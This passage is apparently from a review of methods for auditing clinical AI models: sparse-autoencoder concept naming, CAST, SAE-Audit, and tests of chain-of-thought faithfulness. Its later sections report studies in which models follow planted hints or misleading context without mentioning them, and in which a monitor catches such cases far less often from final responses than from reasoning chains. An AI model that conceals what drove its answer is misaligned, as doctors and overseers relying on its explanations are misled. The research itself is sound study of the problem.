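The most encouraging evidence from clinicians comes from *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), which trained SAEs on the representations that a search system uses to match medical questions to passages, and used MedGemma 4B to name the features. Five medical experts read 30 names, each with one passage, and judged whether the feature would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 (95% interval 74% to 97%). But the 30 features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores in a dictionary of 3,072, so the result doesn't show how accurate a typical name is.

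Across a wider set of features, the correlation between an AI judge's predictions and the real activations was 0.44 on the collection used for naming and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. A list of the most characteristic words did about as well as MedGemma's descriptions. One feature named "pandemic impact" was active on a question about kidney stones and quality of life, so it may respond to "impact" in general.

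Even imperfect feature names can help explain an error. One question in the study was which blood tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scored higher on the features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance, but its value for "infant health" was zero. This shows a developer that the system gave too little weight to the patient's age.

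Doctors can also agree about the evidence but disagree about a feature's name. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might call "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Other features are broad. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examined models of coded hospital records and found that 92.2% of the features in one layer drew most of their activation from a single category, such as laboratory tests or drugs. But the average feature in that layer was active on about 30 codes, and according to the study, staying within a category is a weaker property than representing a single concept.

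### Removing note templates with CAST

Mu and Chen used named features to change a model as well as to describe it. Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), is meant to stop a model from using a note's layout as a shortcut. They applied it to Clinical BERT and Clinical-Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens. Both models predicted 30-day mortality from the 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes described earlier.

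They first trained SAEs on layers 8 and 11 of each encoder, using 200,000 MIMIC notes. The TopK version has 8,192 features and keeps 64 per token. They also tried a Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the first features capture broad concepts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then read the ten passages on which each feature was most active. It described the feature, put it in a category such as "clinical" or "formatting artifact", and judged whether it related to mortality. For diagnoses, it also chose ICD codes from a list returned by a database search, which prevented it from inventing codes. Mu and Chen ran this process three times and marked a feature for removal only if all three runs classified it as a formatting or de-identification artifact unrelated to mortality.

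Finally, they froze the encoder up to the SAE's layer, subtracted the marked features from each token's activations, and trained the layers above on the result:

h′ = h − Σ z_j d_j, summed over the marked features

The method subtracts from the original activations instead of using the SAE's reconstruction, so any clinical or template information missing from the dictionary remains.

The marked features also include one for the move from a "response" section to a "plan" section. It isn't always clear whether a feature belongs in this category. In the example passage for the tick-box feature, "services considered? (x) yes", the brackets are formatting, but the answer may describe what the patient needed. Mu and Chen acknowledge that features like these can carry valid clinical information and recommend that experts review the list.

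No clinician has checked the labels. The three runs agreed fairly well on which features were artifacts (a kappa of 0.75 to 0.81), but all three used the same model with the same instructions, so they could share the same mistakes. Of the features labeled as artifacts in at least one run, only about half were labeled that way in all three. The mortality label seems too broad. In Clinical BERT, nearly four in five features were labeled as related to mortality, so the label does little to separate strong evidence from weak.

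### Working out one concept's contribution

CAST also estimates how much each remaining concept contributed to a patient's score. It works with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, because contributions to the logit don't shrink when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The contribution of concept j is

A_j = Σ_t z_tj (g_t · d_j)

Here z_tj is the concept's value at token t, d_j is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the logit with respect to that token's activations.

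Suppose a patient's note contains "metastatic" and "mets", and the concept "metastatic disease" has values of 2.0 and 1.5 at the two words. If the products g_t · d_j are 0.04 and 0.02, the concept contributes 2.0 × 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.11 to the logit. The model's predicted risk is 10%, which is a logit of ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. Removing the concept lowers the logit to −2.31, which is a risk of 1 / (1 + e^2.31), or about 9%, so the concept accounts for about one percentage point of the predicted risk.

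The formula is an approximation, since a gradient describes small changes and removing a concept may be a large change. Mu and Chen checked it on 30 notes by removing concepts one at a time. The estimated and exact effects ranked the concepts almost identically (a correlation of 0.976), but the estimates were off by 38% on average. An error of that size would put the risk in the example between about 8.5% and 9.3%. An auditor can use the scores to decide which concepts to examine first, but should remove those concepts and recalculate before reporting a number.

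A concept can be given the wrong name even when the calculation behind it is correct. One of the strongest concepts in Clinical BERT appears in the main results as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and raises predicted mortality. But its example passage reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", followed by "drainage", which looks like discharge advice about when to call the hospital. Gemini had described the feature only as worsening or new symptoms. The code search then returned codes for COPD exacerbation and myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. A doctor who saw only the short name would think the model had found lung disease.

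Another concept, for a soft abdomen, raises the predicted risk more on average than any other listed (+0.21), although a soft abdomen is a normal finding. The model may be using it as a sign of a certain kind of note. A third concept lowers the predicted risk and responds to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure", which suggests that some template features stayed in the model.

The concepts for walking independently are the most believable. They lowered predicted mortality in all three types of SAE that Mu and Chen trained, and patients who can walk unaided are usually less frail. But even their example passages come from a standard line in the discharge form, "activity status: ambulatory - independent". An auditor could rewrite that line as an ordinary sentence and check whether the prediction stays the same.

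### Gains and failures of CAST

The table gives the AUROC for each setting. For the third column, Mu and Chen deleted the visible artifacts from the notes and then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, without an SAE.

| Encoder and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from the text | CAST with TopK | CAST with Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
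| Clinical BERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

The first row shows the largest gain, from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the artifacts from the text achieves almost all of it. CAST has a clearer advantage over deletion in the other rows, where deletion did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The first-row gain also nearly disappears when measured by F1, which rose only from 0.294 to 0.300 with the best cut-off for each model.

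Three of the four Clinical-Longformer results are below ordinary fine-tuning. The two at layer 8 are close enough that the difference could be chance. The Matryoshka version at layer 11 is clearly worse: its best F1 was 0.276, compared with 0.329 for ordinary fine-tuning, and its AUROC was lower in nearly all of 10,000 resamples of the test set. Mu and Chen trained each model with one random seed, so we don't know how much these figures would vary with retraining.

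They also tested the finished models on 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III. The AUROC of the best Clinical BERT setting rose from 0.826 to 0.842, while both Clinical-Longformer models at layer 8 again did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. This is a useful check because the older notes use different templates, but they come from the same Boston hospital, and the SAEs' training data included 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. CAST hasn't been tested at a hospital with different forms, which would be the decisive test if template shortcuts are the problem.

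### Checking one model with features from another

CAST requires the weights of the model under audit, which a hospital or drug company using a commercial model doesn't have. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) avoids this requirement by taking the features from a separate open model. The task is to use a clinical trial's registered plan to predict outcomes such as whether the trial will finish and how long it will take.

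Shen used an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama 3.1 8B with 65,536 features. Shen gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, six passages on which a feature was active and six on which it wasn't, and the model proposed two names. In a separate call, the same model sorted twelve new passages, six of each kind, into active and inactive using only the names. Shen scored the sorting with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and required at least 0.7. This threshold allows one error, or two of the same type.

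Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed the test, but only 181 did so without any error. Coin-toss guesses would pass about 1% of names, or 2% with two attempts, so luck explains only a small part of the total. The test is still lenient, because the better of two names was kept and scored on the same twelve passages used to choose it.

A stricter test better measures how reliable the names are. Shen had the 162 features used to predict trial completion, all of which had passed the first test, named and tested again on separate sets of trials. This time 46% passed, and only 25% passed when the test also included passages on which the features were weakly active. The drop fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that weak activations are harder to interpret.

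Shen next fitted a logistic regression, called the concept probe, that predicts the outcome from which concepts are present in a trial plan. Each concept multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For one rectal cancer study, the odds of early termination were 1.25 × 1.25 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.78 × 1.92 = 1.06, or a probability of 52%. The first five factors belong to named concepts and the last combines 30 others. Two of the named concepts, tumour stage and severe disease, come from the same sentence, but one raises the odds and the other lowers them. Another, "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", comes from the phrase "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity", which that name doesn't describe.

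The arithmetic is exact, and an auditor can check every step, but the factors are associations in past trials. For example, naming a specific drug in the plan is associated with a higher chance of completion, but that does not mean adding drug names would make a trial more likely to finish.

In the last step, DeepSeek received the trial plan, a list of the concepts found in it, and how trials with each concept had tended to end. Shen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. As a control, Shen reversed the direction of every line of evidence.

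| Outcome to predict (balanced accuracy, %) | DeepSeek alone | Concept probe alone | DeepSeek with evidence | DeepSeek with inverted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completed or terminated | 61.0 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 42.8 |
| Serious adverse events | 66.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 54.7 |
| Duration above the median | 66.0 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Sample size above the median | 57.2 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 47.3 |
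| Any dropout | 52.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 49.4 |

The evidence raised accuracy by 9.6 to 12.0 points per task. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Shen chose the best way to present the evidence for each task using the same 250 trials used to measure accuracy. With one method for all tasks, the average gain was 9.1 points. In a larger test of one version, with 1,000 trials per task, accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on the three tasks tested. In that test, DeepSeek also wrongly predicted that 39% of completed trials would stop early, up from 31%.

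Inverted evidence lowered DeepSeek's accuracy below its unaided level on every task, though the decrease on the dropout task could be due to chance. This control shows that DeepSeek follows the content of the evidence. The risk of the method is that the model will probably also follow concept statistics that are wrong or out of date. For GPT-5.6 Terra, correct evidence raised the trial completion score from 62.9 to 70.8, while inverted evidence had no clear effect.

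On three of the five tasks, DeepSeek with the evidence scored less than a point higher than the concept probe alone, so it may have done little more than adopt the probe's prediction. Trial completion is the main exception, since DeepSeek scored 71.2% with the named concepts but only 65.7% when given just the probe's predicted answer and probability.

SAE-Audit takes its features from Llama and never reads DeepSeek's activations, although its name may suggest that it does. If DeepSeek predicts that a trial will be terminated and the Llama concepts indicate completion, an auditor has a reason to check the answer but still doesn't know how DeepSeek reached it. The explanations are faithful only to the concept probe. In a deletion test on trial completion, removing the passages that the probe cited changed the probe's prediction 2.6 times as much as removing random passages. The ratio for the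 reasons DeepSeek gave for its own answers was 1.4.

### Whether the features are stable

If two auditors train SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, they may get different dictionaries of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features recur across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, an old general-purpose model. Two features counted as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

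Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. Together, though, they covered a similar region of the activations in every run. The SAE seems to divide that region differently each time, much as the toy dictionary above could describe one token in two ways.

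The features that CAST removes are mostly surface patterns too. A second run might therefore produce a different list of artifacts, even if subtracting the whole list had a similar effect. Mu and Chen didn't test this. Until someone does, an auditor should train several SAEs and report only concepts that recur, though a recurring feature can still have the wrong name. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training change that makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, which would make the recurrence check easier to pass.

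### Whether the dictionary is complete

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four types of sparse autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three types, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

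This suggests that, in hospital notes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would learn a feature for diabetes long before one for a rare metabolic disease. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still lack features for many concepts. The model may therefore have used a rare condition to make a prediction even if the condition isn't in the list of concepts behind that prediction.

A common concept can also seem absent because SAEs absorb narrow concepts into other features, which *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) lists as a known problem. For example, a dictionary might have separate features for infection and endocarditis, but only the endocarditis feature might be active in an endocarditis note. An auditor who searched for "infection" would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

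Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some of their parameters at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored about as well as the ordinary ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing the model (0.73 against 0.72). A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

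Shen found a much larger difference. Experts had labelled a collection of trial criteria with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, and Shen looked for the single feature that best detected each one. Features of the trained SAE reached an F1 above 0.5 for 58 attributes, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for Llama's individual activations. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Shen's random dictionary was untrained, while Korznikov and colleagues still trained the rest of each network. In one of their versions, even the "random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees.

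Shen's comparison of names is less convincing. In it, 46% of SAE features passed the naming test, compared with 20% of random directions. But the SAE features had to pass an earlier naming test to be included and the random directions didn't, which biased the comparison in the SAE's favor.

### When an SAE is worth the effort

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that researchers often conflate different kinds of success. As with probes, a feature can have an accurate name or predict an outcome well without affecting the model's answer. Even a successful edit can mislead, because changing a feature may alter the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

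For predicting a known target, they recommend starting with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels. Shen's results support this. A probe on the values of SAE features predicted trial completion with 69.3% balanced accuracy, and a probe on Llama's plain activations reached 70.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The version that can explain its predictions, which uses only the presence or absence of named concepts, scored 64.8%, about five points below the other two.

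SAEs can also lose accuracy on text from collections they weren't trained on. In Bouchacourt and Brison's study, a search system using 64 active features beat the original on the collection it was trained on (57.1 to 53.1 on a 100-point ranking score), but did worse than the original on another collection of medical papers (68.8 to 77.2).

A hospital that already suspects the model relies on its discharge template can test this more easily by editing the template and rerunning the model than by using an SAE. An SAE is more useful when the auditor doesn't know which shortcut to look for, because it produces a list of candidates. For each suspicious concept that contributes heavily to the prediction, the auditor should read a sample of notes in which it is strongly active and another in which it is weakly active. If the concept's name fits both samples, the auditor should then change the corresponding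 text in new notes and measure the effect on the prediction.

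## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Sparse autoencoders require access to a model's activations, but anyone can read a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a generative model writes before its answer. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers on the technique and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers did this.

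A chain could be such an account. A generative model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so the words in the chain can affect the answer. But the question is still part of the input, so the model may get the answer directly from the question and write a chain that makes no difference. Auditors have three tests for this:

- **Edit the question.** The auditor changes a clinical detail, has the model answer again, and checks whether the new chain mentions the change and whether the answer is different.
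- **Corrupt the chain.** The auditor keeps the question, deletes or alters part of the model's own chain, and has the model continue from there.
- **Remove the chain.** The auditor asks for the answer alone and compares the accuracy.

### Editing a clinical detail

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used these tests to audit 14 models. The corruption test covers all 14, the removal test covers nine, and the question test has results for both chain and answer from 11. They took 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. They made 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the chain and 13 to the question. Eleven of the models are open and small (7 to 14 billion weights), nearly all from 2024 or earlier. The other three are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

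In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, which made it about a different illness. The model still reasoned about the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again. Its new reasoning began "Mountain sickness, also known as acute mountain sickness (AMS), is a condition" and went on to discuss the treatment of AMS.

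Xu and colleagues call the frequency of this outcome the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR):

CDR = edits after which the chain doesn't mention the change and the answer stays the same / all edits

The researchers calculated CDR from edits that reverse a severity, negate a finding ("reports" becomes "does not report"), or change the patient's age or sex. They tested each of the 11 open models on 965 edits, for a total of 10,615. They had not stored the reasoning chains of the three closed models, so they could not calculate CDR for those.

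| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% (the CDR) | 16.6% |

The bottom right cell may be more worrying than the CDR. The answer changed after 19.5% of the edits, and in 85% of those cases the chain didn't mention the edit, so a doctor reading it would not learn what changed the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers from across the study, and both judged the same 10 to be harmful. In one, a model switched a case resembling sepsis to non-urgent.

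Xu and colleagues counted a chain as mentioning an edit if it contained the new word or, for negations, any phrase such as "denies" or "does not". This counts too many chains, because "denies" may refer to something else. As a check, they had a language model, Qwen2.5 14B, which was itself one of the models under test, judge whether the reasoning in each chain used the edit. The overall CDR rose only from 72.9% to 74.3%, though some models' rates changed by several points.

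### Medical models against general ones

| Model | Accuracy (%) | CDR by word rule (%) | CDR by AI judge (%) | Only the answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General* | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 71.9 | 77.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 75.2 | 82.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 60 | 50.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |
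| *Medical* | | | | |
| BioMistral 7B | 38 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| Meditron 7B | 24 | 25.6 | 34.5 | 52.5 |
| Med42 8B | 66 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 15.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 50 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 55 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 16.2 |

Medical training makes no consistent difference. The cleanest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and HuatuoGPT-o1, which was built by training that Llama model to write medical reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1 has a higher CDR than Llama by the word rule but a lower one by the AI judge.

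Meditron's low CDR is not a good sign, because the model is unstable. Its 24% accuracy is about what guessing would give, and its answer changed after 61% of the edits, mostly with no mention of the edit in the chain. An unstable model gets a low CDR even if its chains have little to do with its answers. The small DeepSeek-R1 has a milder version of the same problem.

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM have high rates for a different reason. Their chains average about 21 words, compared with about 160 across the models tested, which leaves little room to mention anything. Without these two models, the overall CDR is 68.5%. Qwen2.5 7B reached 94% with chains of ordinary length, so short chains don't explain every high rate.

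### What an unmentioned edit can show

The CDR is hard to interpret because most of the edits don't change the correct answer. Xu and colleagues report that two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and the original answer stayed defensible in 98.5% of them. That figure includes questions that a clinician found ambiguous, and both clinicians saw no shift at all in only 60.4%. About a quarter of the edits in the sample also seem to have added an irrelevant sentence, which shouldn't change the answer.

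A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore usually keep its answer too. The only evidence of a problem in the 72.9% is that the chain doesn't mention the edit. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should mention a changed clinical detail even when the answer stays the same. Their argument is convincing for mountain sickness, where the chain kept describing the wrong illness, but less so when the edit changes a patient's age from 45 to 75 in a question about how a drug works, since a good doctor might not mention the age in either version. Judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied, roughly 60% of the edits changed age or sex.

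A chain may also reflect an edit without naming it, for example by discussing "a longer disease course" in place of "chronic". The researchers reply that their word rule caught 97% of the chains that a human reader said had registered the edit. That percentage is too high, because chains that the rule had marked as mentioning the edit made up a much larger share of the sample for this check than of the full data. However, their figures also imply that the reader found only one overlooked mention among the 48 chains that the rule had marked as not mentioning the edit (2%, 95% interval 0.4% to 11%), so most chains marked this way do lack it. No reader can tell from the text whether the model took the edit into account in its activations without writing about it.

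Their other reply is that the remaining two tests don't depend on matching words at all.

### Corrupting the chain

For the corruption test, Xu and colleagues cut the model's written reasoning in half, deleted a step, altered a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps. They also removed the stated answer, so the model had to give one again. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 of them stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. The largest falls were 4.1 points for OpenBioLLM and 3.2 for Meditron.

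Some of these edits were too weak to test much. The paper says the substitution replaces "a decisive token", but its appendix shows that the program only changed numbers. In a chain like the one about mountain sickness, the only numbers may be the labels "Step 1" and "Step 2". Swapping two steps leaves all the information in place. BioMistral's and OpenBioLLM's chains were so short that the program couldn't cut them, delete a step or swap steps.

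Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether answers depend on the written reasoning. If a corrupted chain turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers depended on the chain. Xu and colleagues also report how often answers changed, and these figures appear to be above zero.

| Answers that changed (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Med42 8B | Meditron 7B |
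|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain cut short | 26 | 17 | 23 | 53 |
| One step deleted | 14 | 5 | 12 | 43 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the chain | 16 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| One sentence deleted from the question | 41 | 34 | 42 | 72 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the question | 26 | 19 | 26 | 72 |
| Severity reversed in the question | 13 | 11 | 12 | 56 |

The irrelevant sentence in the chain is a control that shows how often any disturbance changes the answer. Cutting the chain short changed more answers than the control did, by 16 points for Qwen2.5 14B and 18 for Med42, so the missing text seems to matter for a sizeable minority of questions. Part of the difference could arise because a model with half a chain has more left to write, and so more chances to reach a different answer. Deleting one step had a much smaller effect, and in Llama it had no more effect than the irrelevant sentence.

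In the lower half of the table, adding an irrelevant statement, such as "the patient's cousin recently travelled abroad", changed answers more often than reversing the severity of the illness. The two rows cover different sets of questions, because only about 14% of questions contain a severity word to reverse. Even so, a changed answer does not prove that the model responded to the medical content.

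Barez and colleagues point out that a changed answer in a corruption test could be a reaction to strange text, which is also a weakness of deletion tests on patients' notes. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because models often have several internal routes to the same answer, and when an auditor blocks one, the model can use another.

### Removing the chain

The removal test covered the nine open models not specially trained to reason. Asking for written reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. Accuracy changed by at most a point for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 14B and Med42, but fell by 10.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 12.1 for Llama and 15.4 for Meditron.

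Xu and colleagues count this as evidence that the chain is unnecessary, which is true for accuracy. But if writing a chain lowers Llama's accuracy by 12 points, the chain must be changing many of its answers, unless the scoring program failed to read some of them. The test also can't separate the effect of a chain's content from the effect of its length. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra tokens gave them more computation. An auditor could add a version of the test in which filler replaces the chain.

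The largest removal test, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), used clinical text instead of exam questions. It covered 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering patients' questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the models. The best models lost the least, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling by 1.6 points and GPT-4o by 3.5. Medical models lost about as much as comparable general models. MedGemma 27B fell by 2.6 points, compared with 2.4 for Gemma 3 27B, and HuatuoGPT-o1 72B fell by 2.9, compared with 2.8 for Qwen2.5 72B.

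The loss grew with the length of the chain. Compared with answering the same items directly, GPT-4o's loss rose from roughly 5% with the shortest chains to 15% with the longest. Chains that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. Losses were smaller when chains repeated more of the note's medical concepts. An AI judge found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and 27.5% of those by Me-LLaMA, a medical model. It found that Me-LLaMA's chains left out important facts 87.8% of the time, compared with 3% or less for the three general models.

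These results measure accuracy, so they don't establish whether any chain of thought was faithful. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the scoring. Several tasks require an exact list of entities or compare the wording with a reference text, and a model may format its answer differently after writing out its reasoning at length. The comparison is also less clear for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which normally reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to.

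Xu and colleagues claim only that their three tests show the chains to be "decorative", meaning that the chains don't drive the answer. They would call a chain unfaithful only if it also misdescribed what did drive the answer. Suppose a model recalls that acetazolamide prevents mountain sickness, settles on it at once, and then writes a chain stating that fact. The chain is decorative, but it gives the real reason for the answer. Xu and colleagues accept that such a chain may still help a doctor check the answer. Even their claim that the chains are decorative is too strong for some of the models, given how many answers changed when they cut the chains short.

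### Hints and misleading context

An auditor can also add something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three closed models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) by adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

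In the same study, the researchers had the models quote part of the question as support for each reasoning step, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. As in the deletion test by Bolla and colleagues, an exam question with several clues that were each sufficient would produce this result even if the model used all of them. The test also edits the question rather than the written reasoning, so it can't show whether that reasoning produces the answer.

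Afolabi and colleagues go further and conclude that deleting steps helped more often than it hurt, but by their own accuracy figures, all three models did slightly worse after the deletions. The confusion comes from comparing two rates calculated from very different numbers of questions. For ChatGPT, the share of deletions that corrected an answer is based on the 8 questions it had got wrong, while the share that spoiled an answer is based on the 92 it had got right.

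They also looked for a bias towards one answer position and found almost none. After three examples in which the correct answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. In a different position test, Xu and colleagues shuffled the options for GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. That fall is surprisingly large, so someone should recheck the scoring.

A wrong diagnosis may be copied from one clinical note to the next until it looks like established history. Real clinical errors are seldom labelled "Hint", so in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared a bare assertion of a wrong answer with fabricated clinical evidence for the same answer. They used 8,627 questions and three models: a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-14B), the larger open model gpt-oss-120b,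 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence (%) | 63 | 43 | 21 |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion (%) | 73 | 62 | 49 |
| Final response silent about the evidence (%) | 10 | 54 | 52 |
| Final response silent about the assertion (%) | 73 | 93 | 87 |

The last two rows come from a subset of 1,153 questions. The assertion misled every model more often than the evidence did, and the responses mentioned the assertion less often. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option rose by 71 points when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

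R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b output a full reasoning chain as well as a final response, and the chains mentioned the misleading text much more often than the responses did. Across both models and both kinds of misleading text, only 2% to 19% of chains did not mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found a similar gap on general questions in 12 open reasoning models. A keyword search found acknowledgements of a hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. A more careful classification of the chains gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Three classification methods applied to the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

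The gap matters because companies such as OpenAI withhold the full reasoning chains of their strongest models. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a monitor to look for misled answers without telling it what they had planted. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from the chain and 23% from the final response. It caught at most 32% from any model's final responses. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. Without that guidance, the monitor caught 46% from gpt-oss-120b's chains.

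Their most informative experiment used 40 chains in which R1-14B gave the planted answer and never mentioned the planted text. They cut each chain at regular points, attached the first part to the original question with the misleading text removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still gave the planted answer, the influence must have come through the chain, because nothing else in the input contained it. In the typical chain, the planted answer reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through when the planted text was fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The researchers had no matching chains from questions without planted text, so the later rise may just reflect when the model normally commits to an answer.

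This design avoids the problem of strange text because R1-14B wrote the whole chain itself. The results also differ from those in Xu and colleagues' study. These chains did drive the answer, but they did not reveal where it came from. However, the experiment covers only one small model and cases the researchers had selected for a strong effect.

GPT-5.4 is the newest closed model in any of these studies, and the evidence about it comes only from its final responses. Hospitals using a newer model should repeat the tests, which require just a set of questions and access to the model's output.

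### The dispute over chains as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful chain. Each step must affect the conclusion (causal relevance), and the conclusion must depend on the reasoning given (causal dependence). The chain must include every critical cause (completeness). It should also follow accepted standards of reasoning (soundness), though they relax this condition because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

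A chain of thought is incomplete if it leaves out a hint that decided the answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They think such omissions are likely because a model processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences that can describe at most part of that processing.

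Other researchers object to drawing this conclusion from hints. According to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe the broader position that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. For example, a doctor who hears a colleague suggest lupus may recheck the findings, agree, and explain the diagnosis by the findings alone. That explanation isn't false, even though the suggestion prompted the recheck. Barez and colleagues partly accept this, since they don't require a chain to report every internal computation. But they argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous when people rely on the chain.

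The disagreement depends on whether the omitted cause was critical, which an experiment can often determine. If the doctor would have diagnosed lupus without the suggestion, leaving it out does little harm. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly without a hint, but usually followed a wrong hint when given one. The hint was decisive there, so an explanation that cites only medical findings misleads the reader about why the answer changed. The objection is stronger when a hint only tips a close decision, or when the model would have given the same answer anyway.

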